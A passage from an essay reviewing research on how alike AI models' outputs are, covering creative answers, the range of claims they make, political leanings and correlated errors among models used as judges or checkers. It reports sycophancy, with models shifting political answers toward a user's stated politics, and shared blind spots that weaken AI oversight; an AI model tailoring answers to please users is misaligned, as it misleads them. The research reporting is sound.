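The first result partly reflects the form of the answers. When Wenger and Kenett counted only one-word uses, the distances were 0.708 for models and 0.850 for people, so the gap halved. The Divergent Association Task is stronger evidence because everyone writes ten single words, and the models' answers were still more alike than people's. The human results also resembled those from in-person tests that other researchers ran before chatbots became common, so it is unlikely that participants secretly using AI distorted the comparison.

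*Large language models are homogeneously creative*, published in PNAS Nexus in March 2026, found that answers from unrelated models differed only slightly more than answers from versions of one company's model. On a longer version of the Alternative Uses Task, the average distance between answers was 0.445 for seven unrelated models and 0.441 for five versions of Meta's Llama. The study's main weakness today is its age, since the models include GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5. Listing uses for a fork is also fairly different from what people usually ask an assistant to do.

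In *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026) tested models under conditions closer to ordinary use. They gave 23 open models 390 open-ended requests in 13 languages from OpenAssistant, a dataset with answers written by volunteers. The average similarity between two answers to the same request was 0.657 when they came from different people, 0.750 when they came from different models, and 0.857 when they came from the same model.

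Different models gave more similar answers than different people did in 12 of the 13 languages. The exception was Basque, one of the languages the models handled worst. In general, the better a model could translate into a language, the less varied its answers were relative to people's. The study could not test whether greater competence in a language causes this reduced variety. If it does, better support for neglected languages could make models' answers in them more uniform.

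The models' answers were also about four times as long as people's. When Davey and colleagues cut every answer to 500 characters, the gap between one model and a group of people barely changed. The gap was smaller with one of the two other embedding models they tried, but it appeared in all 13 languages on every measure, including a simple count of shared letter sequences. They did not repeat these checks for the comparison between different models, so that comparison depends on one embedding model and texts of very unequal length. Each request also had only about three human answers.

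Despite these limits, comparison with the human figure suggests that a style common to models accounts for part of the similarity that Schaeffer and colleagues measured. They found a value of 0.70 to 0.72 for different ideas, but could not tell whether it was due only to the shared request or also to a common style. Davey and colleagues used the same OpenAI embedding model, and people's answers averaged 0.657 even though some of them presumably shared ideas. The comparison is rough because the requests and languages were different.

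Evidence from stories depends less on embeddings. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (D K and Hatzel, 2026) compared stories by 10 models with human stories from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people write fiction from a short prompt. The study collected similarity judgements from people and three automatic methods, and the models' stories were consistently more alike than the human ones. The leading models tended towards a generic plot that resembled individual human stories, but their stories lacked the variety of the human set as a whole.

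A similar pattern appears in essays by a single model. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) describes an analysis of 2,200 college admissions essays in which each additional human essay contributed more new ideas than each additional GPT-4 essay.

Whether people's answers are more varied than models' can depend on the measure. In *Synthetic Consumer Insight Generation with Large Language Models* (2026), people used words more evenly than any model when they completed sentences. But they were only average on a measure of how far answers concentrated on the most common words, because many people mentioned the same popular destinations.

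### Whether better prompts are enough

Schaeffer and colleagues tried five other ways of asking for a metaphor, such as telling the model that it was a poet known for startling images. All five spread the answers more widely in the embedding space. An AI then classified the answers by idea. With the most effective wordings, the most common idea's share of the answers it could classify fell from 48% to about 35%. But the share of answers it could not classify roughly doubled, and the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, an increase that could be due to chance. The new prompts clearly changed the language, but they may not have produced many more ideas.

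Studies that compare models with people give less reason to think that prompts or temperature settings can make answers more varied. Wenger and Kenett told models to be bold and promised them $200 for the highest score. The average distance between models on the Alternative Uses Task rose from 0.459 to 0.576, which closed about two-fifths of the gap with people. D K and Hatzel found that neither a higher temperature nor instructions about what to avoid made stories meaningfully more varied. *IDEAFix* (2026) tested prompts meant to steer models away from obvious solutions. Individual ideas became more novel, but different models still tended to propose the same kinds of digital technology.

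A prompt can therefore give one user a less common answer without making answers much more varied across users. If everyone asks for an unexpected metaphor and the models have the same second most likely answer, users will converge on that one instead.

### Whether models are becoming more alike

Newer models still repeat themselves. Schaeffer and colleagues found an average similarity of 0.805 between answers from the same model, in line with the original study. Qiu and colleagues examined 15 open models, one from each of five families for each year from 2024 to 2026. Of the 22 within-model measures that changed significantly, 17 showed increasing repetition.

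Whether different models' answers are becoming more alike depends on the measure. Embedding distances between them fell by 10%, which agrees with earlier research by Patel and colleagues that found convergence from 2023 to 2026. But distances measured by sentence matching, which tracks human judgements better, rose by 9.6%. The models also varied in size from year to year and were mostly small, so neither figure is a reliable guide to the assistants that most people use.

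### What a matched human baseline would settle

There is strong evidence that individual models repeat themselves on open questions. There is also fairly strong evidence that groups of models give less varied answers than groups of people, because the results from creativity tests, chat requests and stories agree. Researchers have not established how large the difference is for the questions people ask most, whether it holds for the newest leading models, or whether it is growing.

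A matched human baseline would help measure how much the similarity among models' answers differs from the similarity among people's. Several hundred people could each write one answer to the same 100 Infinity-Chat requests, at a similar length to the models' answers, and independent readers could sort all the answers by idea without knowing who wrote them. If 80% of people also compared time to a river, the models would be reproducing a human habit. If only 40% did, two people would both choose a river 16% of the time, compared with about 65% for two of the models' answers.

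Collecting answers from people is difficult because the participants may use AI themselves. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small online trial with three requests and discarded it because they suspected that models had written most of the submissions. Supervised sessions would reduce this risk, and answers written before chatbots became common would reduce it further, provided that they respond to the same requests.

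The comparison should also reflect how people use assistants. Comparing one answer from each of 20 models with one from each of 20 people would understate the uniformity that users encounter, since many of them share the same assistant. In the figures from Davey and colleagues, average similarity is 0.857 for answers from the same model, 0.750 for different models and 0.657 for two people. If two random users had a 40% chance of using the same model, the average similarity of their answers would be 0.4 × 0.857 + 0.6 × 0.750, or about 0.79. This is higher than the figure for different models and well above the figure for two people.

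## How many distinct claims models make, and whose knowledge they carry

Wright and colleagues counted the distinct claims made by 27 models to measure the range of information in the models' answers, rather than how similar the texts are. The models were released between 2023 and 2025 and come from OpenAI's GPT series and the open Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. Versions of the study have appeared under two titles, *What and Whose Knowledge?* and *Epistemic Diversity and Knowledge Collapse in Large Language Models*.

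### Counting 70 million claims

To simulate many people asking about the same subject, the researchers used prompt templates from *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025), which are based on real users' requests, such as "write a blog about" followed by a topic. They excluded requests for songs, stories and outlines, picked 200 of the remaining templates at random, and combined each with 155 topics. Thirty topics were general, such as marriage and nuclear weapons. The other 125 concerned 12 countries and included the Falklands War, Nelson Mandela and K-pop.

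Each model answered every prompt once from memory and once with retrieval, which gave it relevant passages from Google results. This produced 1.7 million answers. Llama 3.1 70B then split the answers, three sentences at a time, into about 70 million single claims, or roughly 41 per answer.

Wright and colleagues next had to decide which claims were the same. Embedding similarity alone is not enough for this, because "Claude Shannon is the father of information theory" had a similarity of 0.94 to its own negation. They therefore used a program trained to recognise implication, and matched two claims only if each implied the other. They checked each claim against only the six most similar earlier ones, which still required about 744 million checks.

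Finally, they calculated the Hill-Shannon diversity of each model's claims on each topic. The 200 answers covered between 20% and 80% of a model's claims, depending on the model, so the researchers removed claims at random until coverage was equal. A model that gave everyone the same 41-claim answer could not score above 41.

### Models compared with a web search

For comparison, Wright and colleagues searched Google for each topic and counted the claims on the first 20 and the first 40 suitable pages. The table shows averages across topics. The figures for models in general and for 20 pages are regression estimates.

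| Source of claims | Effective number of claims |
|---|---|
| Average model, from memory | 940 |
| Average model, with retrieval | 1,596 |
| 20 Google pages | about 2,330 |
| GPT-5, the best model | 2,621 |
| 40 Google pages | 3,110 |

Every model scored lower on diversity than the 40 web pages from Google. Google's score was 18.7% higher than GPT-5's, so GPT-5's was about 16% lower. Wright and colleagues' text and the University of Copenhagen's press release, *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026), both mistakenly describe GPT-5 as more than 18% less diverse. The true gap is probably larger, because the web pages covered less than 20% of the claims available through search, and a comparison at equal coverage would raise Google's score.

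Diversity had also risen since 2023 in three of the four model families. GPT-5 scored more than five times as high as GPT-4o, and Gemma 3 scored much higher than earlier Gemma models. Qwen models hardly changed overall, and the largest Llama and Qwen models became less diverse.

News coverage emphasised the gap. The Danish newspaper B.T. warned in a headline that one-sided use of chatbots could lead to knowledge collapse (*Ensidig brug af chatbots kan resultere i videnskollaps*, 2026). TechRadar used a stronger headline, *AI chatbots are slowly choking humanity as research shows a 'vicious cycle'* (Cawley, 2026). ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Give You a Smaller Slice of Knowledge Than Google* (2026) was an exception. Its headline mentioned the gap, but its summary began with the improvement.

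The improvement deserves more attention, because knowledge collapse is a narrowing over time and these models mostly became more varied. But people's information could still narrow. Someone who used to read many websites and now asks only GPT-5 gets less varied information, even though GPT-5's answers are much more varied than GPT-4o's.

### Retrieval and model size

Retrieval raised the average model's score by 70%, with the largest gains on topics about the United States, India, Russia, France and China. Wright and colleagues had searched Google from the US, and gains were larger where the search results were more varied (a correlation of 0.73 across the 12 countries and the general topics). Retrieval can therefore pass on the narrowness of a search engine's results. It could also lose its advantage if AI-generated text filled the pages it draws on.

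Larger models made less varied claims, with estimated scores of 1,130 for small models, 910 for medium ones and 724 for large ones. Wright and colleagues suggest that large models memorise more of their training text and so return to the same likely claims. But GPT-5 had the highest score of all, so a more capable model does not necessarily make less varied claims.

Wright and colleagues did not measure accuracy, so small models may also score well because they make more mistakes. Errors might help explain why answers from memory were more varied for Ethiopia, Saudi Arabia and Brazil than for most other countries. Until someone checks a sample of the claims for accuracy, the result for model size is a poor reason to prefer small models.

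### How far to trust the counts

Strict matching makes all the scores too high. "The Berlin Wall fell in November 1989" implies "The Berlin Wall fell in 1989", but not the reverse, so the program would count them as two claims. In a separate check of claims that the program had left ungrouped, about 14% belonged in an existing group. The ranking would not change if this affected every source equally, but the wording of a fact probably varies more across 40 web pages than within one model's output, so strict matching may exaggerate Google's lead.

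The result also depends on the number of pages. GPT-5 scored above the estimate for 20 pages, and few people who look up "democracy" read even that many, so the baseline covers more than one searcher usually reads. But it covers less than the web offers, because the researchers made only one search per topic while giving each model 200 different prompts. Two hundred different searches would have found many more pages.

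Wright and colleagues compared the claims made by the most diverse model in each family using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two models make the same claims equally often and 1 when they have no claims in common. The divergence between models was high, which suggests that asking several models would broaden a user's information, and the divergence between models and search was even higher. Other evidence shows that models give similar answers to open questions. The difference in methods may explain these results, because comparing embeddings can make different facts look alike, while strict matching can make the same fact look different. Two small samples of one model's answers would also diverge if the model made many rare claims, so the figures should be compared with the divergence between batches of answers from the same model.

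The study has a limited scope. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra and other models, which may have closed the gap. Every topic had a reasonably developed article in English Wikipedia, so the study doesn't cover obscure subjects, where a lost source matters most. All the prompts were in English. Filling templates with topics may also affect the answers. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) reports that the political stances of GPT-5.4 mini and Grok 4.3 depended partly on whether researchers filled in templates or generated whole prompts.

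*On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar, 2026) reduces the problem of errors by counting only valid answers. The researchers asked ten models to write about a well-known member of a profession, such as a chemist, and compared the names with lists on Wikipedia. In ten attempts at a prompt, each model named between 1.9 and 4 different valid people on average. Together, the models named only 2% to 24% of the people on each list. When asked to prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers, models repeatedly gave Euclid's proof, although mathematicians have published at least 200 proofs.

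Low coverage of a long list is not necessarily a fault, because the prompts asked for famous people, and human writers might choose Einstein just as often. Models could also produce many more names when asked. With ten answers per prompt, follow-up requests for alternatives added a median of 83 valid names across all prompts, and asking for a list in one message added 51. But asking for more can also produce errors. When researchers repeatedly asked Qwen 2.5 for new names, 71% were invalid.

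### English and local knowledge

A model could make thousands of claims about Korea and still omit most of what Korean writers say about it. To test for this, Wright and colleagues used GPT-5 to split Wikipedia articles in English and in local languages into claims. They then looked for these claims in the models' answers from memory and calculated the effective number of matching claims.

For five of eight countries, the answers reflected significantly more knowledge from English Wikipedia than from the local-language version. The other three showed no clear difference. Topics about the United States were better represented than those about any other country.

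Part of the gap may come from the test. The models answered in English, and software may miss more matches when comparing claims across languages. An English article that contains more claims also offers more chances to match. Someone who asks in Korean might get more local knowledge. The finding is still relevant to anyone who asks about Korea in English, but it cannot show whether the models lack Korean knowledge or leave it out of English answers.

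A shortage of text in a language can also make models worse at representing its speakers' values. Kazemi and colleagues, cited in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026), found that GPT-4o's error rates in reflecting different societies' values were five times as high for languages with few digital resources as for those with many.

### How researchers compare models' opinions with people's

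Models also express opinions. A model asked for an essay on immigration, for example, may argue for a position as well as give facts. To see whose views these opinions resemble, researchers usually ask models questions from public surveys. Many use the World Values Survey, whose latest wave covers 66 countries and regions with more than 1,000 respondents in each, according to *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025).

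Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic introduced an influential early example, GlobalOpinionQA, in 2023. They compared the probability a model assigned to each multiple-choice answer with the share of people in each country who chose it, and found that the model's answers were closer to opinions in some countries than in others.

The comparison again used a measure based on the Jensen-Shannon divergence. If pᵢ is the share of people who choose option i, qᵢ is the model's share and mᵢ is the average of the two, then:

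JSD = ½ Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ/mᵢ)

If a country splits evenly between yes and no and the model always says yes, the divergence is about 0.31. Comparing whole distributions reveals a lack of range that averages can hide. If half a country chooses 1 on a ten-point scale and half chooses 10, a model that always answers 5 or 6 will be close to the average, but nobody in the country chose either answer.

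### What models say by default

In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) used everyday requests to compare models with people. They showed 15,000 people in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India several replies to such requests and asked which they preferred. For example, a user who is grieving might want either religious comfort or secular advice. The replies varied along two scales from research on the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from concern for economic and physical security to self-expression.

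People's preferences were spread widely around the middle of both scales. The replies that all 21 models wrote in English fell almost entirely on the secular and self-expressive side. Only 41% of people scored at least as high on both scales as the lowest-scoring model replies. The bias was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved towards the traditional side.

Some of the spread among people is due to chance, because each person judged only 20 of the 60 prompts, while each model answered all of them. But chance cannot explain why nearly every model fell on the same side. Simply asking one model for four replies that represented diverse values raised the share of sets that included a traditional reply from 15% to 60%.

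Models from different companies also take similar positions in political writing. Röttger and colleagues had eight models from 2024 write about 212 issues and classified each text on a scale from wholly positive to wholly negative. On at least 70% of issues, each model took a single stance in most of its texts, often a neutral one. The average divergence between any two models was at most 0.02. This is much lower than the divergence between models' claims, partly because there were only six response categories instead of thousands of claims. The low divergence in stance suggests that models can use different facts and still reach the same position.

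Agreement was sometimes desirable, since the issues included racism and domestic violence. But the models also took the same side on disputed questions. On 17 of the 20 issues with data on American voters, the models were closer to Democrats than to Republicans. The voters were visitors to a political website, so they may not be typical. The models disagreed most clearly about Chinese politics, where Alibaba's Qwen was more favourable to China's political system than the American models were.

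Newer studies have found a similar tendency, with exceptions. Seven of the eight models in *PoliticsBench* (2026) leaned left in role-played conversations. The eighth, Grok, leaned slightly right, but not by a statistically significant margin. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave 66 models a questionnaire that Swiss politicians had answered before an election. All the models clustered left of the parliament's centre, whichever country they came from. Leading models from 19 families agreed with one another more than members of the same Swiss party did (92.3% compared with 88.6%).

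### Why forced-choice answers can mislead

Barmettler gave leading models the official summaries of 48 Swiss referenda and asked them to vote yes or no. In contrast to their questionnaire results, most agreed more with centre and centre-right parties than with left-wing ones, and a model's position on the questionnaire did not predict how it voted.

The models also differed. GPT-5.4 voted with the Swiss public 97.9% of the time and Grok only 60.4%, mostly because Grok rejected 45 of the 48 proposals, progressive and conservative alike. GPT-5.4 may have memorized some of the results, since all the referenda took place between 2021 and early 2026. It also gave the same answer in all four Swiss languages 98% of the time, while Mistral's model did so only 50% of the time.

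Technical choices can have an even larger effect. Libovický asked four small models questions from the World Values Survey, rescaled the answers to run from 0 to 1, and measured the average squared difference between the models' answers and people's. A Mistral model that explained its reasoning before answering differed from Americans by only 0.022 when he sampled its answers repeatedly. When he made it choose the most probable word each time, the difference rose to 0.188, more than twice the difference between Germans and Iranians (0.069).

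The model also did not necessarily combine opinions as people do, even when it matched their average answers. People who want religion to have a stronger role in society may be more likely to hold traditional views about mothers and work, but many of them don't. The Mistral version that best matched Americans' individual answers linked its opinions much more rigidly than Americans did.

A model's answers also depend on who seems to be asking. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, asked six models political questions with and without a sentence about the user. Without that sentence, the models were closer to Democrats than to Republicans on 70% to 77% of 500 strongly partisan questions. This share fell to between 14% and 43% when the user claimed to be a conservative Republican, and rose to between 85% and 93% when the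 user claimed to be a progressive Democrat.

One explanation is that the models treat an ordinary survey question as coming from someone on the left. When Törnberg and Schimmel asked the models to guess who was asking the question, 94% of replies named a researcher, pollster or academic. When asked which answer that person wanted, the models chose the Democratic one 75% of the time. These replies may not show how the models reach their answers, but naming the user's politics clearly changes those answers.

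Standard surveys can therefore make models seem more uniform than they are in use. If a conservative and a progressive both mention their politics, the same model may give them opposite answers. But many users never mention their politics. In the everyday requests that Zhang and colleagues tested, these users would mostly have received replies that expressed the same secular and self-expressive values.

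## Whether models make the same mistakes

Taking the majority answer of several models guards against mistakes only if the models make different ones. Suppose three models are each right 90% of the time. If their errors are independent, at least two are wrong on 2.8% of questions (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³). If all three make the same mistakes, the majority answer is wrong on 10% of questions, as often as a single model.

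Shared mistakes matter more than shared answers because when models agree on a wrong answer, it looks confirmed. Accuracy scores can't show how often models share mistakes, since two models that each score 90% might miss the same questions or entirely different ones. Researchers have to compare the models' answers question by question.

### How often models choose the same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' mistakes using data from two public leaderboards. Stanford's HELM had answers from 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, and a Hugging Face leaderboard had answers from 349 models to 12,032 questions. For each pair of models, the researchers calculated how often the two chose the same wrong option on questions that both got wrong. Including correct answers would have made any two accurate models look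 alike.

When two models both got a HELM question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Each question had three wrong options, so random choices would have matched a third of the time. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which had ten options, the models matched 42.3% of the time on average, compared with 12.7% for random choices. Every pair of models on Hugging Face and nearly every pair on HELM matched more often than chance.

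Models from the same company matched more often, but on HELM by only 2.2 percentage points. Accuracy mattered more. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average matched about 13.5 points more often than two average models. Choosing the best model from each of two rival companies may therefore be a poor way to get independent opinions.

The comparison with random choice is weak because wrong options are rarely equally tempting. If one of three wrong options attracts 75% of all errors and the others attract 12.5% each, two models that err independently will still choose the same wrong option 59% of the time when both are wrong (0.75² + 2 × 0.125²), which is almost exactly the HELM result. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure ignores that some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others and that some questions are harder.

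### Similarity after allowing for accuracy

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure called CAPA that uses all the questions, including those the models got right:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that two models pick the same option if each chooses according to the probabilities it assigns. Chance agreement is what two unrelated models of the same accuracy would reach if they spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. For two models that are right on 80% of four-option questions, chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 × ⅓, or about 0.653. If their observed agreement is 0.8, CAPA is about 0.42. A score of 0 means agreement at the chance level, and 1 means complete agreement.

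The researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. More accurate models were more similar, and the trend was steeper among post-trained models than base models, possibly because developers use similar instruction data. This matters for safety because, as models improve, people find their mistakes harder to spot and have more reason to rely on AI checks, but the AI doing the checking may be increasingly likely to share those mistakes.

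### When one model marks another's work

Developers already use models as judges, which score other models' answers to rank them, filter training data or supply rewards. To test whether judges favour models like themselves, Goel and colleagues had 39 models answer 8,707 difficult questions in their own words. Nine judges then marked the answers as right or wrong without seeing an answer key.

Judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Accuracy explains part of this correlation, because accurate models tend to resemble accurate judges. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlations fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, a large Qwen model accepted 71% of the answers from a much smaller Qwen model and 67% of those from a large Llama model. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, the Llama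 model got 51% correct and the smaller Qwen model got 41%.

Kim and colleagues show how shared mistakes alone can produce such a bias. In their test, the judge marked an answer as correct whenever it matched the judge's own, so a model gained credit for every mistake it shared with the judge and lost credit whenever it was right and the judge was wrong. Judges overrated models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated stronger ones. Excluding a judge's own answers from a ranking, as some leaderboards do, does not remove this bias.

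These studies used models that are now old, but newer judges also share errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared recent judges from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek with two "decision models", which return only a probability for each permitted verdict and write no reasoning. When a decision model called Jev was most confidently wrong, 96.0% of the other judges' verdicts repeated its error, compared with the 50.3% expected if errors were independent. The companies' more expensive models repeated these errors too.

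Some of these apparent errors may reflect a standard that the models share. On six of the seven sets of material with graded scales, Jev and all three conventional judges gave lower marks than the human raters. The humans may have been following unwritten conventions that no model knew about. Even so, adding another judge would not correct the harshness for a developer who wants to know what people think of an answer.

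Shared mistakes also limit what one model can teach another. Goel and colleagues trained stronger models on labels from weaker ones that already specialised in the task. The stronger models' average accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, above their teachers' 79.2%. They gained more on tasks where teacher and student had initially made different mistakes. This link was much weaker, but still present, after adjusting for the accuracy gap between teacher and student.

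### How difficult questions can look like dependence

Models can make the same mistake because a question is hard. Two students who have never met will probably both miss the hardest question in an exam, even if they used different textbooks.

Suppose two models each answer the easy half of a set of questions with 99% accuracy and the hard half with 81% accuracy, for an average of 90%. Their errors on any given question are independent. Both are wrong on 0.01% of the easy questions and 3.61% of the hard ones, or 1.81% overall. An analyst who knew only their average accuracy would expect 1% (0.1 × 0.1) and might conclude that something links the models.

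Larger differences in difficulty can make models' errors look strongly dependent. If two models always answered four-fifths of the questions correctly and each independently had a 50% chance on the rest, average accuracy would again be 90%, but both models would be wrong on 5% of questions. The correlation between their errors would be 0.44, entirely because some questions were harder than others.

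Jo and colleagues therefore included difficulty in the baseline. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing, which describes each answer with one formula:

Pr(model j is correct on item i) = σ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ)

Here θⱼ is the model's ability, dᵢ is how easy the item is, and aᵢ is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. The function σ turns the result into a probability. The researchers estimated these numbers from the models' answers, subtracted each predicted probability from the actual result, and checked whether the remainders were correlated. If two models both fail an item they were predicted to pass, that counts as evidence of dependence.

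They applied this to the HELM questions, with 72 models. Each answer option was a separate item, so the baseline could also account for some wrong options being more tempting than others. Most of the excess agreement found with simpler baselines disappeared, and some pairs of models agreed slightly less than expected. The result was similar when each question counted as one item. Nikhil Garg co-wrote both the Kim study and this challenge to it.

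Goel and colleagues concluded that difficulty was not a significant explanation for their trend, because average similarity was nearly the same across difficulty levels and rose only slightly for the hardest questions. But they tested whether similarity changes with difficulty, whereas Jo and colleagues measured how much agreement remains once the baseline includes each item's difficulty. Both teams also estimated difficulty from the models' own results, which is another problem.

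### How a better baseline can hide real dependence

Suppose every model gives the same wrong date for an event because they all learned it from one encyclopedia. An analyst who estimates difficulty from those models' answers will classify the question as hard because the models get it wrong. The baseline will then predict the shared error, so the analyst will detect no dependence between the models' errors.

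Jo and colleagues demonstrated this by repeating the analysis with only OpenAI's models, which probably share much of their design and training. The correlation between them fell to the level of noise. It reappeared as the researchers added other companies' models, whose different answers showed that some questions were hard only for OpenAI's. Forty simpler programs of one type, which predicted people's incomes, also looked independent until the analysis included programs of other types. The HELM result is therefore ambiguous. Its models may share few errors beyond those that difficulty explains, or they may all be so similar that the method cannot detect the similarity.

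A theorem in the same work shows that the problem is not limited to this method. For any pattern of right and wrong answers, there is some baseline under which the models are independent. The proof gives each question a hidden property that determines which models will answer it correctly. Such a baseline explains every shared error, so the analyst learns nothing from it. Jo and colleagues also proved that the unexplained correlation shrinks to zero as a baseline becomes flexible enough to fit the data. They observed this when their baseline described each model by up to 64 separate abilities instead of one.

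Some baselines are still better than others for a given purpose. A baseline that absorbs the effects of shared sources is unsuitable for testing whether models have learned from too few sources. Jo and colleagues advise testing several reasonable baselines. They also advise using a varied set of models and questions, which they proved makes the estimates more stable.

Their own analysis found some monoculture in a larger and more varied set of 451 mostly open models from Hugging Face. When they allowed for two kinds of ability, the models formed two clusters. These seemed to follow who had made the models and which model families they came from, and did not correspond to skills such as mathematics or reading.

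### Ways to separate difficulty from dependence

One solution is to measure difficulty without using the models. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) used datasets in which 100 people had labelled every item. In the main task, they decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli used their disagreement about an item to measure its difficulty, then gave 1,000 items to nine models from seven families and treated the people's majority answer as correct.

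The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. A formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent votes, where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent judges. Even an unlimited number of such judges would be equivalent to only 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The nine models' majority answer was right 72.0% of the time, while independent models with the same error patterns would have reached about 94%. Kohli estimated that difficulty explained only 6.8% of this shortfall when divided into three levels, and 13.5% when divided into ten.

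This is much stronger evidence of dependence than a count of shared errors, though an item that people find easy can still be hard for every model. The "correct" answer was also only a majority opinion. When all nine models were wrong, about half of their errors were contradictions that most people did not see, which might reflect a stricter reading of the instructions. Ambiguity cannot be the whole explanation, because the nine models were still worth only 2.7 votes on items where at least 80% of people agreed. People's errors overlap too, but panels of ten people were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes.

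Human labels can show that models share mistakes that people do not. They cannot show why, but an experiment on training could. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) distinguishes errors that come from the training data from those that come from chance events during training, such as random starting values. Retraining on the same data with new random values may correct a chance error, but it will not help much if the data lacked the necessary information.

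They give the example of a rare group of qualified people who are missing from the data. If the group makes up one person in 1,000, a random sample of 1,000 people has about a 37% chance of including none of them. Five models trained on a sample that missed the group would all lack the same information. If each model had its own random sample, the chance that all five missed the group would be only about 0.7%.

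Researchers could apply this to language models by using the test suggested earlier to compare two groups of otherwise identical models. Models in one group would learn from the same corpus, with different random values, and models in the other would learn from corpora with no documents in common. Both groups would need the same amount of text and the same average accuracy, and would answer the same questions, so that question difficulty would affect both. If two models trained on the same corpus were both wrong on 5% of questions, and two trained on separate corpora were both wrong on 1.81%, sharing a corpus would account for the extra 3.19 percentage points.

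Researchers could then keep the corpora separate and vary whether models share human ratings or teacher models, to see how much post-training contributes. The experiment would probably have to use small models, because training dozens of large ones would be very expensive. Two halves of Common Crawl would contain many of the same popular misconceptions, so comparing models trained on web pages with models trained on, say, printed books would be more revealing.

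### Using one model to check another

For someone who relies on a second opinion, a shared error is equally harmful whether it arises because the question is hard or because the models are dependent. In the example with easy and hard questions, the majority of three independent models would be wrong on 4.7% of questions, rather than the 2.8% calculated from average accuracy. The remedy, however, depends on the cause. If the usual models share a blind spot, a model with different training may help, but if the question is too hard for current models, the user needs a more capable model or another kind of evidence.

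Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, set out what determines whether a check fails. If two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the share of false claims that both accept is:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

If a model and its checker each accept 10% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, 4.2% of false claims get past both. A checker with a correlation of 0.26 would reduce this to 3.3%. A checker with the original correlation that accepted only 5% of false claims would reduce it to 2.9%. A more accurate checker can therefore be better than a more independent one.

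Tests by Gorbett and colleagues on 15 open models from five families support this. They mostly used probes, which are small classifiers that judge whether a claim is true from a model's internal activity. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the average error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Using a second model from a different company therefore does not guarantee a better check.

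Adding more models also has limits. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Every model failed on the same 17 of 330 problems (5.2%), so no system that votes on or selects from their answers could have scored above 94.8%. Because 17 is a small number, the true rate of shared failure could plausibly be anywhere from 3.0% to 8.1%. Multiple-choice tests can hide such failures, probably because at least one of many models will guess correctly. When Chen asked graduate-level science questions without answer options, every model failed on the same 12.7%.

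The average correlation between pairs of models' errors doesn't determine how often the whole group fails. Suppose three models each miss 10 of 100 questions, and any two of them have two misses in common. Those counts fix every pairwise correlation, but the majority could be wrong on either two questions or six. It is wrong on two if all three models miss the same two questions, and on six if each pair shares a different two, in which case all three are never wrong at once.

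In Kohli's three language tasks, the panel was never more than 0.2 percentage points better than its best member, and on one task it was 6.5 points worse. A panel can still be useful to someone who does not know which model is best, since it may well beat a model chosen at random. When all nine judges agreed in the main task, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. If their errors had been independent, a unanimous verdict would almost never have been wrong.

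Disagreement remains a useful warning, because if a question has a single correct answer, at least one model must be wrong. Users can also find some shared errors without knowing the correct answers. Gorbett and colleagues asked models separately whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether it is larger. If two models accept both statements, they share an error. But if both consistently say 61 is larger, the test misses the error. Of the claims that two models typically both accepted on three harder datasets, 8% to 37% were false, but contradictions of this kind could prove only 2% to 11% false.

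The most direct safeguard is to test the exact combination of models on questions from the intended field with known answers, and count how often they are wrong together. A hospital, for example, could use past cases with confirmed diagnoses. This measures how often checking one model against the other would fail, which can't be determined from each model's accuracy or developer. Where a joint error would be serious, the final check should use a source other than a model's output, such as a laboratory test, the original document or a run of the program.

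## Whether AI makes people's writing, ideas and research more alike

Similar answers from AI models make human work less varied only if people keep those answers. A student can delete a chatbot's opening paragraph, and a programmer can ask for an unusual method. People can also express different ideas in similar words. Two letters to a council may share polished phrases even though one requests a new bus stop and the other objects to it. Researchers therefore need to measure form (wording, style and layout) separately from content (ideas, claims and methods).

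### Experiments with stories and ideas

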